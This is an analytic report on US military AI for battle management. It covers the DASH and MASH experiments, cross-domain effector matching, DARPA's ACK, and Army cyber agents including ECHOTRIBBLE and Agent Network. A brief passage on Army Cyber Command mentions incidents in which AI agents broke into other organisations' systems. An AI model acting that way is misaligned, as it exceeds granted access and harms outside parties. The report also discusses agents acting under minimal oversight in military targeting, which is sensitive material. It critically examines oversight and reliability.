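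The solicitation calls for a partial order, so the software may leave some options unranked against each other. In the launcher example, the rockets arrive within three minutes, while the jammer puts fewer civilians at risk. A partial order could place both above the cruise missile, which arrives too late, and leave the choice between them to the battle manager. A single score, like those in the assignment problem, would make that choice depend on a number someone had set beforehand.

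DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes what operators saw. When a task came in, the software copied it and listed the available effectors in order, often with reasons. The effectors included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said that a harder task might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them, and that finding these by hand is slow.

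*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's official account, reports that the software took less than ten seconds to generate options and produced 30 times as many as people alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a battle manager could read in the time available.

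Other officials gave figures that are hard to reconcile with these. Col. John Ohlund, who by then led the team behind the model, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. An airman who took part said the process took about ten minutes by hand. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, told reporters that people needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

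Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the AI's speed as "400 times faster" by comparing how many plans each side produced per unit of time. The AI produced ten plans in eight seconds, while the humans produced three in sixteen minutes. The calculation is correct, but the AI's total time was 120 times shorter, and a battle manager who needs one good plan gains nothing from the seven additional ones unless the first three are bad.

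Ohlund's sixteenfold gain would fit Gen. Claude's 16 minutes if people took another 52 seconds to choose from the software's list, for a total of one minute. But Ohlund was describing the machines' recommendations. The counts of options also differ, since ten against three is a little over threefold, not thirtyfold. Perhaps one man counted the options on the screen and the other counted everything the software generated. Gen. Claude also spoke of courses of action, which include more than matching a weapon to a target, so the two may not have been describing the same task.

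Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. For a tool that produced 6,000 solutions, 70 percent validity would mean 1,800 invalid ones, and 90 percent would mean 600. Their rank matters more than their number, because an invalid option in first place may lead to a failed attack, while one in 280th place does no harm. The Air Force has not published a validity figure for the top-ranked options.

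### An infrared weapon under cloud

As an example of the software's mistakes, Gen. Claude told The War Zone that a tool would match a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. The sensor finds a target by its heat, which thick cloud can block. The weapon might be in range, available and powerful enough, so every other entry on the screen could look right.

Finney told DefenseScoop that software in some experiments had made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. He explained that people take the weather into account without being told to, but an algorithm has to learn to do so. Gen. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. The mistake resembles the one in the two-target example, where nobody updated the table after the weather turned bad.

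The War Zone called such errors hallucinations in its headline. That word usually refers to a language model making something up, such as a weapon that doesn't exist. Here the software left out a real condition, which is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is false. Eliminating hallucinations won't necessarily fix this problem.

A simple warning might have helped. The solicitation called for software that would "expose uncertainties, gaps, and conflicts" in its matches. A tool without weather data could have displayed that gap beside every weapon that depends on clear skies, and the battle manager could then have looked outside or asked a forecaster.

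Gen. Claude's remedy was to keep a person in the loop to confirm that each plan would work. That check depends on the person knowing the weather over the target and the type of sensor on the weapon. An air battle manager probably knows both for Air Force missiles. But Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the sprint, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he would presumably find it harder to spot a similar mistake involving one of them.

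### DASH 3: a complete plan

In September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams on full courses of action. Some problems were ordinary for the Air Force, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their airfield. Stranger tasks for the crews included protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting and gathering intelligence on an unusual electromagnetic signal.

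In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent. Ohlund also said the software was up to 90 percent faster. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent would leave almost two minutes, so the two speed figures must reflect different measurements or loose rounding.

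Ohlund explained the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Because the real data is secret, the organisers used unclassified substitutes, so operators couldn't rely on the figures they knew from work.

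Many of them forgot or misremembered the new figures. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said.

Before the software could use those documents, the team behind the 97 percent score had to convert all the data to a common format, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form that its tool could process. The "under one minute" doesn't include this work, and how long it took is unknown. In a war, someone would have to repeat part of that work whenever the commander's guidance or the weapons data changed. Current language models could probably do much of it, but a person would then have to check their translation.

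The simulation again did not include weather. Staff instead told the operators about its effects, for instance that an airfield had closed. Software can easily handle a closed airfield by removing an option from the list. Cloud over a target is harder because the software needs information about which sensors it affects. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but that doesn't show whether the tools would still have proposed the infrared weapon.

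### Is 97 against 48 a fair comparison?

The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. The scores of the other tools and of the best crew are not public.

Picking the best of seven results also favors tools that got lucky. Suppose that each tool would produce a valid plan 90 percent of the time in the long run and that judges scored 30 plans from each. If the scores are independent, there is about a 76 percent chance that at least one tool would have 29 or more valid plans (97 percent or higher, rounded). Luck could therefore make a good tool look excellent, but it is very unlikely to raise a tool's result from 48 percent to 97 percent.

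The unfamiliar problems are a more serious weakness. A crew that did well on the air strike and badly on the drifting ship could easily average 48 percent. Ohlund's team has published only the totals, and without separate scores for each problem, readers can't tell whether the software was better at the work battle managers do every day or only at work they had never done.

Testing people on unfamiliar problems can still be justified. CJADC2 would give an air battle manager access to ships, satellites and cyber teams, and few battle managers know all of these well. The low score may realistically show how they would perform if they had to plan with them tomorrow. Software is one possible remedy, but longer training might also help, as might a naval liaison officer, who in an air operations center would know what could be done for the ship. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley mentions a liaison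 officer in the trial.

The 48 percent score is per option, so crews may have failed on fewer than half the problems. If a crew offers three options and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one will be valid about 86 percent of the time. A commander carries out only one plan, so the most useful comparison would be between how often the crew's preferred plan was valid and how often the software's first choice was.

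The trial gives good evidence that software with well-prepared data can quickly produce usable plans for people who don't know the weapons involved. AI has improved a great deal since September 2025, and tools built today would probably do better, but the human side of the comparison would be no more representative.

### Software alone and people with software

Most of the headline figures compare people with software. But the Air Force intends people to use the software, and people working with it can get quite different results.

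| Sprint | People alone | Software | People using software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline, no figures | More than twice as many problems answered; three times as many valid solutions | Average decision time down sevenfold |
| DASH 2 | About 10 or 16 minutes, depending on the speaker | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options; 70 percent valid for one tool | Faster, no figure |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48 percent valid | Under a minute; 97 percent valid for the best tool | No figure |

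The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is the only figure in the table that clearly describes people and software working together. It is much smaller than the 120-fold difference in Gen. Claude's account of DASH 2, and the time people spend checking the software's output may explain why. If software produces a list in eight seconds and a battle manager spends two minutes checking it, the task takes 128 seconds, which is 7.5 times faster than 16 minutes by hand. Faster software could save at most eight of those seconds.

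None of the published figures shows whether people improved or worsened the software's answers. In DASH 3, a battle manager might have caught the few bad plans from the best tool, or rejected good ones because they relied on an unfamiliar naval system. Operators who had trouble remembering the weapons data while planning would need the same data to check a plan, although checking a plan is often easier than making one.

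In DASH 2, researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the software. The U.S. Department of War says the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the center of the process, but its account includes none of the measurements.

### Why the operators came to trust the tools

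First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an air battle manager in DASH 3, was sceptical at first because planning is so difficult and nuanced. She told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", which gave her a good starting point and increased her trust. She seems to have meant that the plans were mostly complete, not that they were right 80 percent of the time. If so, someone still had to finish them, and the total time should include that work.

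According to DefenseScoop, the reasons given with the rankings in DASH 2 made operators more confident. A good reason can help an operator find a mistake, for instance by mentioning an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. But an explanation can sound convincing while leaving out the condition that matters, as with the weather errors. Mohan saw the tools give inaccurate results and fail to recognise a message, so the operators had some experience of the tools' faults.

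The companies' programmers often sat beside the battle managers and changed the software at their request. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it probably also made the battle managers more inclined to like it than a crew at another base would be on receiving the finished product.

Too little trust would also be a problem. The War Zone describes earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The Air Force needs operators to trust valid recommendations more than invalid ones. The plans for DASH 1 and DASH 2 included measuring operators' confidence. Comparing their confidence in good and bad recommendations would show whether they could tell the difference, but only the operators' remarks are public, and most of those come from the Air Force's own articles.

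### How many plans, and who judged them

The Air Force hasn't published how many crews took part or how many plans it scored in any of the sprints. If the best tool's 97 percent in one sprint is a rounded share of valid plans, the judges must have scored at least 29 of its plans, because one failure among 28 or fewer would round to 96 percent or less. The 48 percent for people could come from as few as 21 plans. If the samples were that small, a few different judgments would noticeably change the result.

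It is also unclear what made a plan "viable and tactically valid". A judge might accept any plan the aircraft could physically carry out, or reject one that exposed a tanker to enemy missiles for no good reason. A strict rule could put the human planners at a particular disadvantage, because they were working from memory and might get a missile's range slightly wrong in an otherwise sound plan. Judges might also have scored plans differently if they knew which ones came from software, and it is not publicly known whether they did.

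According to the notices for the first two sprints, missed decisions would be counted, such as a target that the crew never noticed. Cannon's figure for DASH 1 is related, since the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did. There is no equivalent for DASH 2 or DASH 3. Without one, a crew that answers five problems perfectly and overlooks 15 could appear more accurate than a crew that answers all 20 with a few mistakes.

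Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that building courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force could carry out. If software performed each step with 97 percent reliability and the errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only about 67 percent of the time, unless someone caught the mistakes. The 2025 sprints tested three of the steps separately, and the Air Force first ran those three together in May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

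## Matching across services, and into space and cyberspace

The Air Force's 2025 sprints put space systems and cyber teams on the same list as missiles and aircraft. Software can rank them in seconds, but an air battle manager can't order their use. The manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect", Col. John Ohlund told Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Rankings of space and cyber options are also less reliable, because the facts behind them are often secret, uncertain or out of date.

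### One row in the table

To fill in the assignment table, the staff can use earlier firings to estimate the rocket battery's chance of success against the missile launcher. For the cyber team to succeed, it must still have access, prepared in advance, to a network that the launcher's crew depends on, and its tool must then work. If the team estimates a 50 percent chance that it still has access and a 90 percent chance that the tool works given access, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

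A solver that treats this as an independent 0.45 chance of success on each attempt will overestimate the benefit of a second attempt. It will calculate the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds as 1 − 0.55², or about 70 percent. But there is a 50 percent chance that the access has gone, in which case both attempts fail. The real figure is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.1²), or just under 50 percent, and further attempts cannot raise it above 50 percent.

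The effect may also work only once, since an enemy who notices it can close the gap it relied on. Unlike a battery that fires one of its 12 rockets and has 11 left, a cyber team that silences one launcher for ten minutes may lose its chance to disrupt the whole air defence network a week later. A decision to use the team should therefore take into account the value of any later uses that might be lost, but the officer hunting the launcher can't estimate that value because those uses belong to other commanders' plans.

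The results of cyber effects are also harder to see. A drone can film a burning launcher, but a launcher with a dead data link looks much like one whose crew is waiting. Suppose the staff would fire a rocket only if the cyber effect failed. The cyber team saves them a rocket 45 percent of the time, but only if they can see the result. Otherwise they have to fire the rocket anyway, although passing aircraft may have been safer in the meantime.

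Some effectors are left off the list because they are secret. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink revealed only in September 2026 that the US military has weapons in orbit, according to a headline in Williams (2026), *Defense Business Brief*. The joint doctrine for cyber operations, *JP 3-12*, refers planners to a classified appendix for missions outside US networks. Its December 2022 revision is unclassified, but only people with Pentagon access cards can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023).

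The last difficulty is authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2012 law under which the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations "upon direction by the President". A probability in a table can't represent that requirement, so the software needs a separate entry for who can approve an operation and how long that person usually takes.

In an older article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Carter, Feick and Undersander argued that offensive cyber "is not so different from other capabilities" and belongs under the joint force commander. They noted that early efforts to keep space separate from the other domains had also failed. They have a point about several of the differences above, since conventional operations share them. A commando raid needs long preparation, nobody can reuse a cruise missile, and bomb damage inside a bunker is hard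 to see. Space effectors are often easier to schedule than cyber ones because orbits are predictable, so the staff can enter a 40-minute wait for a satellite. A cyber team could likewise supply its own row, with a probability, an earliest time and an expiry date. Secrecy and authority would remain issues, because better estimates don't change who may see an effector or order its use.

### How a staff asks for a cyber effect

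The U.S. Army's *Cyberspace Operations and Electromagnetic Warfare* (2021) describes a manual process for requesting an offensive cyber team. An Army corps and the units below it have to use this process because they have no such teams of their own.

A cyber and electronic warfare working group on the unit's staff starts the request. The group picks targets that meet the commander's criteria, and the staff who coordinate artillery and other fires add the approved targets to the same priority list as those for rockets and aircraft. The group also recommends entries for the no-strike list and the list of targets that need special care. Once the commander agrees, the staff send a request for support up the chain of command with all three lists and what they know about the target.

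The request goes through the headquarters for land forces to the joint task force, which runs the whole operation. If the task force approves the target, it enters the target in the joint targeting cycle and passes the request to one of four cyber headquarters, which direct the teams that carry out attacks. The region determines which headquarters receives it. A request from an Army unit in the Pacific goes to a headquarters run by the Navy's cyber command, while one from the Middle East goes to a headquarters run by the Army's cyber command.

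The format of a request can also cause delay. Army units had their own format for requesting cyber effects, which US Cyber Command does not accept, so the land headquarters has to convert each request.

If the corps, the land headquarters, the task force and the cyber headquarters each took five minutes, they would use up all 20 minutes of the launcher's exposure before a cyber team started work. The process suits a target that the staff chose days earlier.

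Jamming is quicker when the unit has a jammer and the authority to use it. Otherwise the request goes up one level at a time until a headquarters can help or the highest one refuses. A headquarters may refuse because of priorities, timing, authority or a conflict with other jamming. To request a jamming aircraft, the staff use the same form as for an air strike, plus a supplementary one.

### ACK and the market for effects

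DARPA tried to replace some of this paperwork with a market. Its *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs* describes the programme, known as ACK, as a decision aid for choosing sensors, effectors and supporting units from any service. It names three obstacles: commanders can't see what other domains have available; each domain has its own missions and authorities, so what it would give up by lending a unit is hard to judge; and someone has to compare the resulting options quickly.

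ACK borrows from online commerce. It treats a commander who needs an effect as a customer and the units that could provide it as suppliers. Each supplier has a "virtual liaison", software that does part of the job of the liaison officers in an air operations center. When the commander asks for the launcher's radar to be out of action for ten minutes, the liaisons check their units' workloads and reply with offers. Tim Grayson, who headed the DARPA office in charge, described an available unit as one that "raises its hand", according to C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020). The software then combines the offers. It might pair a satellite's sensor with a jamming aircraft and a tanker, or a drone with the rockets. With 12 sensors, 15 effectors and 20 supporting units on offer, there are 3,600 ways to choose one of each.

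The market also lets a supplier offer an effect without revealing how it would produce it. A cyber team, for example, could promise to disable a radar for ten minutes without disclosing its methods. But this secrecy prevents the customer from checking the offer. If two secret suppliers rely on the same satellite link, the software may treat one as a backup for the other, even though a single failure would stop both. Someone with access to both programmes would have to look for such overlaps.

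Grayson said that ACK did not deal with how a chosen aircraft reached its target. DARPA left the flight path to another programme, ASTARTE, because a jet or missile may have to cross other countries' airspace. An offer can therefore look good in the market but fail later because there is no route, unless the two programmes exchange data before the commander chooses.

ACK had its public trial between 31 August and 4 September 2020, in an Air Force demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020). An air commander faced incoming cruise missiles. In the full release, which ASDNews reprinted, programme manager Col. Dan Javorsek said the software analysed thousands of options and recommended a set of units and a plan for directing them. After the commander chose, the software sent the plan to other systems,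 which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

The commander made the decision, but the steps before and after it were automatic. DARPA's release doesn't give the number of options, out of thousands, that the commander saw. That number matters because a single recommendation leaves little to compare. The release also doesn't give the time saved or a result for people working by hand. The trial ended with fighters shooting at cruise missiles, a match that an air commander might well have chosen unaided. It was a good test of whether the connections worked, but it provided little evidence about whether a market could bring in an unfamiliar space or cyber effect.

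DARPA continued the work. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports that the defence company BAE Systems won a $6.5 million contract in 2021 to develop its part of the software, following one worth about $3.1 million in December 2019.

### MASH and the government's orchestrator

In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH linked the three decisions the service had tested separately the year before. Six companies and a military team spent two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for it, and four allied countries sent observers.

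Space Force members, known as Guardians, worked beside Air Force battle managers and criticised the tools' reasoning. One of them, 1st Lt. Abby Warner, came from an electromagnetic warfare squadron, so the crews had someone who knew what a space unit's jamming could do.

Each run combined tools from different companies, which had not designed them to work together. The Air Force Research Laboratory connected them with an "orchestrator", software that passes data from one tool to the next in an agreed form. The orchestrator also needs an agreed vocabulary, which programmers call an ontology. For example, one tool might call a fighter "available" when it has enough fuel, while another uses the word for a fighter with no other task. The second tool may then assign a fighter that is already committed elsewhere. A shared definition prevents that mistake if someone has recorded the earlier commitment.

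DARPA had taken a different approach in 2020. Its integration program, STITCHES, generated separate translations between existing systems instead of imposing a common standard. That suits forces that still use 40-year-old equipment. The orchestrator requires companies to write for a common interface, which is more work for them but lets the government replace one tool without rebuilding the rest. The government also owns the orchestrator. The laboratory's Kevin McFarland says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the Air Force is no longer tied to one vendor's closed system.

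Competing tools are harder to judge when they form a chain. If each of the seven teams offered a tool for each of the three decisions, there would be 343 (7³) possible chains, far more than a two-week event could test properly. A good matching tool may score badly because the tool before it proposed the wrong action. To tell which matching tool was best, the laboratory would have to test each one behind the same first tool or give them all identical inputs.

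The battle managers saw the same screen whichever company's software was running, which makes the system easier to learn. But in 2025 operators found faults in particular tools, such as a missing weather check. An operator who has learned to distrust one tool needs to know when it is running, and a uniform screen could hide that unless it names the tool.

Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. If he meant five or six in the same time, each took about eight to 12 minutes, though this is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week, but the crews' growing experience and the programmers' corrections both contributed to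 it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends again pointed to much faster decisions.

MASH also clarified the battle manager's job. Ohlund wants the software to consider every possible effect in every domain so that staff can give "the right commander" better options. For a cyber effect, this means that the person who approves the plan isn't the one who works with the software and knows its faults. The general may receive a polished package without learning that the battle manager doubted one of the options. Faster planning also doesn't shorten the wait for approval. If a plan takes ten minutes instead of 60, but the cyber headquarters needs two hours to approve it, the total falls from 180 minutes to 130.

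### Are the challenges the same in every domain?

A Guardian led a mixed crew in a later DASH sprint, which the Air Force described in September 2026. Veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which included distance and supply problems and rules of engagement that changed during the run. The sprint used the orchestrator again, and another laboratory program compared runs with and without the companies' tools as the runs happened, so operators and programmers could see the tools' effect immediately.

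Frost concluded that a battle manager's fundamental cognitive challenges are "domain-agnostic", meaning they are the same for aircraft and satellites. Airmen and Guardians both must combine a lot of complex data and set priorities under intense time pressure. Maj. Erik Murdock of the Space Force went further and called their decision-making challenges "identical".

The narrower version is believable, because an officer who has six alerts and time for three has to choose, whatever the alerts are about, and a display that sorts them well should help in either domain. Henley reports that data and direct observation supported the finding but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how similar the two groups' workloads or mistakes were.

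The claim that the cognitive challenges are "identical" is harder to defend. A battle manager comparing rockets with fighters mostly has to judge numbers on the screen. A battle manager considering a cyber effect has to decide how far to trust a promise from a team whose methods are secret, whether to use an option that may not be available again, and whether the effect worked. These are also cognitive challenges, but they differ in kind from sorting alerts. Ohlund himself said after MASH that air and space operate on different timelines and distances.

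The trials were also unclassified, so crews could practise with invented space and cyber effects whose details everyone in the room could read, which removed one of the main differences. Although MASH included cyber, naval and ground problems, the people solving them came from the Air Force and Space Force. To extend the finding to cyber, the laboratory would have to test cyber operators in a scenario where some offers are secret, some accesses have expired without notice and the approving headquarters responds late.

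If the narrow finding holds, the services can share an interface and much of the training on it. They would still need separate data on each kind of effector, and an operator who is excellent at ranking air strikes would need a specialist to explain what could go wrong with space or cyber options.

### Agents as members of a cyber team

Army Cyber Command is using agents to do the work of the cyber team itself, so the agents are part of the effector rather than part of the software that selects it.

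In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians, to build agents for specific jobs, including developer, data engineer and two kinds of analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that by August the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day. By October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

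US Army Cyber Command treats an AI agent much like a recruit. It trains the agent for one job, to the same standard as a person, and lets it practise in an isolated test network. The agent must qualify for its job before its first mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. People then check its work, retrain it after mistakes and gradually let it do more. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides whether an agent may perform a task unsupervised.

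Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that all work still had a human in the loop. Ceder adds that the agent teams checked in with their human team every day. An agent can do a great deal between daily check-ins, so this arrangement is closer to supervision than to approving each action, unless people also approve the important steps in between.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If a person needed even a tenth of the original time to check that work, it would take about 13 working days. The command could accept the delay, check only samples or check with other software. That choice would affect the kind of evidence the board has when it decides whether to relax the rules.

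None of the agents had strayed from their limits by October, according to Eubank, who credited a tight framework. That is encouraging, especially after incidents in which agents from leading AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. But the command intends to loosen those limits, and the record so far is weaker evidence of how the agents will behave once it does.

Defence may need looser limits first, because attacks can arrive faster than people can respond. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that at an exercise in April, the Army and technology companies discussed which processes they could eventually automate fully. Project Griffin, which grew out of such talks, is meant to produce agents that take defensive action automatically. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army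 official worried that the agents could themselves become targets. An agent that can act without human approval is more dangerous if an enemy takes control of it.

### The documents on offensive agents

A week after Eubank's assurance, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gave details of an Army Cyber Command programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. According to a document for potential contractors, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that, according to public records, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The command and its partner organisation received 65 proposals, heard from five companies and chose one on 8 October, without naming it. They planned to have a prototype around 23 November.

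The requirement doesn't contradict Eubank, who was describing the agents the command uses now, but it suggests where the command wants to go. It also moves the human decision earlier. People would set "predefined triggers" that determine what an agent attacks and where, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report. Whoever approves those triggers approves a category of future actions. An officer who signs a raid plan also approves many strikes at once, but can read the list of them first.

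An agent could also damage other systems on the way to an approved target. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company, asked whether an agent might disable an American water utility because an enemy was using its computers. In the manual procedure, the staff send a no-strike list with their request, and people at several headquarters can compare the two. An agent working with minimal oversight would have to recognise a protected system itself, even one that nobody had thought to list. Bot Mutiny reports that Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

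## Agent Network: agents that scan without being asked

The agents in the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plans would attack when conditions matched triggers that people had set. Agent Network, the Pentagon's project for battle management and targeting, should stop before an attack and show options on a commander's screen. The new feature is that the agents would produce these options without being asked.

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will be military decision-making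 and "predictive targeting", but does not define the second term. The Pentagon wants units to share agents over a common network instead of each building its own tools.

"Within seconds" probably means seconds after the data arrives. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One. If an image takes ten minutes to arrive, a launcher that is exposed for 20 minutes will stay exposed for only ten more after the agents start work.

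The project builds on Palantir's command-and-control software, which underpins Maven, and on the work of Lumbra, a company founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer. Lumbra makes orchestration software, which assigns tasks to agents and coordinates their work. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the software's main components. Nebula manages the agents and traces each of their claims to the original data so that a specialist can check it. StarChart links facts from different datasets and labels them by sensitivity. Astrolabe enforces rules on the agents and keeps evaluating them after they pass deployment tests.

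### "Kill chain execution"

Agent Network began as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. There the Department of War (2026) gave the project a wider scope than it did in June, with agents supporting battle management and decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to the June announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders stay in charge of every decision.

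The two descriptions are compatible if "execution" means helping people carry out the kill chain, for example by drafting the order and checking the damage afterwards. But the June wording is also open to interpretation, because an agent that picks one vehicle out of thousands and shows it to a commander has selected it in the ordinary sense, even if the commander decides whether to attack. The June statement also describes how the system works now. The project's stated purpose had not changed by September, when the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office still had the "kill chain execution" description on its website.

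Hegseth's strategy put the projects under heavy time pressure. Each has a single accountable leader, reports progress every month and had to give its first demonstration by actual users within six months, by 9 July. The Pentagon announced Agent Network two weeks before that deadline. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He ordered the AI office to measure how quickly it deploys the projects and to judge AI efforts by their usage and their effect on missions, but he set no limit on errors.

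The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and a board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. In a speech that month, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He had some reason to be impatient, since Stanley said in September that getting from a call for proposals to permission to run software on a military network could still take 18 months, by which time the underlying models would be long out of date. But the June announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and the board may be able to waive some of the requirements that make testing rigorous.

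### The language models already in Maven

Agent Network can build on several tools based on large language models that Maven users already have. CSIS describes three of them, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users upload and analyse documents, for instance by asking which of 40 patrol reports mention a launcher. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing functions that use a language model, such as one that turns each patrol report into a row of places, times and vehicle types.

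These tools can also use data from outside Maven. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into the system and an agent suggested next steps. But an interactive assistant runs only when a user asks a question. A staff could make it work more like Agent Network by giving it a permanent goal and having each new detection trigger it.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting becomes fifty times faster, which is more than faster data gathering alone could achieve according to Cukor's figures. The official's estimate came with no description of how it was measured.

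The models behind the tools may change because the Pentagon labelled their supplier, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. It did so after Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models. Courts have reached different conclusions about the label.

### An invented pipeline, step by step

The public descriptions of Agent Network don't cover its internal design, so the following example is invented. It uses the launcher from the earlier sections.

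In the morning, an officer gives the agents a standing goal: report any mobile missile launcher that could threaten tonight's flights. The battle manager no longer has to watch the map for launchers, but someone has to word the goal and set its limits. If the officer tells the agents to search within 50 kilometres of the flight path and the missiles can reach 80, the agents will not report a dangerous launcher 60 kilometres away.

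The officer also sets a threshold for how confident the vision software must be before it raises an alert. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles a day and ten of them are launchers. With a low threshold, it flags nine launchers and 1 percent of the other vehicles, or about 109 alerts. At two minutes each, these take more than three and a half hours to check. With a higher threshold, it flags seven launchers and 0.1 percent of the others. The staff can check these roughly 17 alerts in about 34 minutes, but the software misses two more launchers.

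In the afternoon, a drone films a vehicle leaving a wood, and the software flags it because its confidence score crosses the threshold. The battle manager no longer decides that this vehicle deserves attention, and instead has to notice what the agents have not shown. At the higher threshold, three launchers are hidden among almost 10,000 unflagged vehicles. An officer who looked at 100 of those at random would have about a 3 percent chance of finding even one. Looking at vehicles that scored just below the threshold would be more productive, as would feeding in old footage of known launchers to see whether the agents report them.

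How soon the agents react depends on how often they check their sources. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Checking each one every ten seconds would take about 1.5 million checks a day, compared with about 52,000 at five-minute intervals. The longer interval would delay an alert by two and a half minutes on average. The number of checks matters because the Pentagon is short of computers that can handle secret data. Harper reports that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, called this shortage one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. Someone therefore has to decide which sources the agents check most often.

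The agents now look up each nearby unit's position, fuel, munitions and current task, and check the no-strike list. In DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency imagines agents for intelligence collection, operations, fires and logistics exchanging such information across a headquarters. His agency was building a shared connection to intelligence data based on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI tools to outside systems.

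The battle manager no longer calls the rocket battery or the air staff, but has to check the replies for gaps. If the no-strike database fails to respond, a badly built agent may treat the missing reply as proof that no protected sites are nearby. Other gaps come from data that nobody has connected, including databases that the agent's developers don't know about. An official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* said the department lacks "a good grasp" of where its data is.

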